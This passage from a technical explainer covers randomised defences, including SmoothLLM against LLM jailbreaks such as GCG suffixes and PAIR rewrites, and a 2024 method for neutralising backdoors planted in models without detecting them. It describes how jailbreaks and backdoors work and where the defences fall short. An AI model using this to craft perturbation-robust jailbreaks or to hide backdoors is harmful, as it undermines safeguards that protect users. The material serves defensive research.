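Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier by sending it queries. The median attack changed 31 pixels, while a similar attack on an ordinary network needed nine. The true limit for the median image lies between the eight pixels they proved and the 31 their attack needed.

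The guarantee depends on the attacker leaving most pixels untouched. If the attacker changes every pixel by up to 8/255, every possible selection of pixels contains altered ones.

### Random typing errors in prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied a vote over randomly altered copies of the input to language models. It was designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks use an automated search, such as the GCG attack, to find a string of odd characters to add to the request. Changing a tenth of those characters at random often makes the jailbreak fail.

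SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each and runs the model on all of them. It then checks how many of the responses are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the defence works with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1−α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to N,

for an even number of copies N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%.

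To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it makes the certificate much weaker than those for images. Smoothing and ablation measure the vote on the image itself, then bound the effect of any attack within the limit. The SmoothLLM formula applies only to attacks already known to be fragile. An attacker can search for a prompt that survives random character changes, and the theorem does not limit how successful that search can be.

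In the original tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With more than six copies and enough replaced characters, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of another attack, PAIR, on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR rewrites the request as persuasive text in ordinary language, which a language model, like a person, can still understand with a few typing errors in it.

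Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Random character changes have no useful gradient, so the researchers attacked a smooth imitation of the defence and then tried the resulting attacks on the defence itself. This is weak evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks, since poor imitations had made BaRT look much stronger than it was.

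The random changes also make ordinary requests harder to understand. Changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection against attacks like PAIR as moderate and not worth the loss of ordinary performance. It proposes changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt instead.

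Robey and colleagues reduced this loss by returning the model's answer to the original prompt unless every altered copy got a harmful response. In their tests, this restored performance on an instruction-following benchmark while keeping a similar level of protection.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

Random self-correction comes closest to Lipton's mask. It makes a program that is right on most inputs reliable on every input, including those an opponent picks. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published the method in 1990, and Lipton published related work in 1991.

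The simplest case is a function f that takes a string of bits, returns one bit and is linear, meaning that

f(x XOR y) = f(x) XOR f(y)

for all x and y. Suppose a program P is meant to compute f but is wrong on a fraction η of all inputs. To find f(x), the user draws a random string r and computes

P(x XOR r) XOR P(r).

If P is correct on both inputs, the XOR of its answers is f(x), because linearity gives f(x XOR r) XOR f(r) = f(x). The string r is uniformly random, and so is x XOR r for any x, for the same reason that a one-time pad hides a message. P is therefore wrong on each input with probability η. The two strings depend on each other, but the probability that at least one answer is wrong is still at most 2η.

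For example, let f be the XOR of the first and third bits, and suppose P is wrong on the input x = 1011, where the correct answer is 1 XOR 1 = 0. If r = 0110, then x XOR r = 1101. If P is correct on both r and x XOR r, it returns 1 for each, and the XOR of those two outputs is 0, the correct answer for x.

Repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes errors rare. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 10% of the time, and the majority vote over 11 attempts is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time.

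Like Lipton's mask, the string r prevents P, or whoever wrote P, from recognising the question that matters. But here the user both applies and removes the mask, so nobody else has to know it. The user can remove it because linearity determines how it changes the answer.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors, which are hidden faults that a developer plants in a model. In the paper's example, a tax office buys a model that flags fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on ordinary returns, but the seller can get any return approved by slightly changing how the address is written. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

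In self-correction, the buyer queries the model on random inputs and combines the answers, without needing to detect any tampering. To affect the result, the seller would have to corrupt the model's answers on a large share of all inputs, and the buyer would notice this when measuring the model's accuracy on a small labelled sample.

The proofs make no security assumptions about the model, but they do need assumptions about the correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues treat three cases:

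- **Strings of bits.** The correct labels are close to a weighted sum of parities (XORs of selected bits), in which every parity that appears has substantial weight. A standard algorithm finds these parities by querying the model, and the buyer estimates their weights from independent data.
- **Linear functions of real numbers.** The correct labels are close to a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.
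- **Polynomials of real numbers.** The correct labels are close to a polynomial of limited degree.

All three also assume that the ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over their range.

The method for bits produces a complete new model. It runs in polynomial time for functions that depend on only about log n of the n bits. Researchers believe learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer. The other two methods correct one answer at a time, and the number of queries they need does not grow with the number of input values.

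With real numbers, querying the model at r and x − r fails because x − r is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the range of valid inputs, where the model's accuracy is unknown. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the answers at the two points determine the answer at x. They repeat this several times and take the median, which removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

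This method needs a very accurate model. In a ball with many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies near the surface, so two random points on a line from the centre are usually close together and far from the centre. Extending the line back to the centre magnifies small errors in the model's answers at those points. The basic proof allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input values. With 3,072 values, guaranteeing an answer to within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within about 0.0000016 on most inputs. For polynomials, the loss of accuracy grows further with the degree.

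Randomised smoothing cannot remove backdoors in this way, because it queries the model only on images close to x. A seller who corrupts the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood controls the vote. Smoothing would then certify the wrong label, since its theorem guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Why image labels have no known rule of this kind

An adversarial example is also a rare input on which a mostly accurate model fails, so self-correction would protect against adversarial examples if it worked for photographs. But it requires two properties that photographs are not known to have.

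First, the model must usually answer the random questions correctly. XORing a photograph of a cat with a random string produces noise, which has no correct label, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs does not predict its behaviour on noise. Using a second photograph instead of the random string does not help, because the result is not an ordinary photograph either.

Second, the answers have to determine the label of the original image, just as they determine the original value for linear functions and for the discrete logarithms mentioned earlier. Nobody knows a formula that recovers a photograph's label from such answers.

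Image labels do follow some simpler rules, such as that a mirrored or slightly shifted cat is still a cat. These rules relate an image only to close variants of itself, so the attacker's perturbation remains in the variant. Self-correction, by contrast, works because each question, taken alone, is independent of x.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions common in real data have a suitable structure. They also suggest using the model's code or parameters, which their current methods ignore, to find more sophisticated rules.
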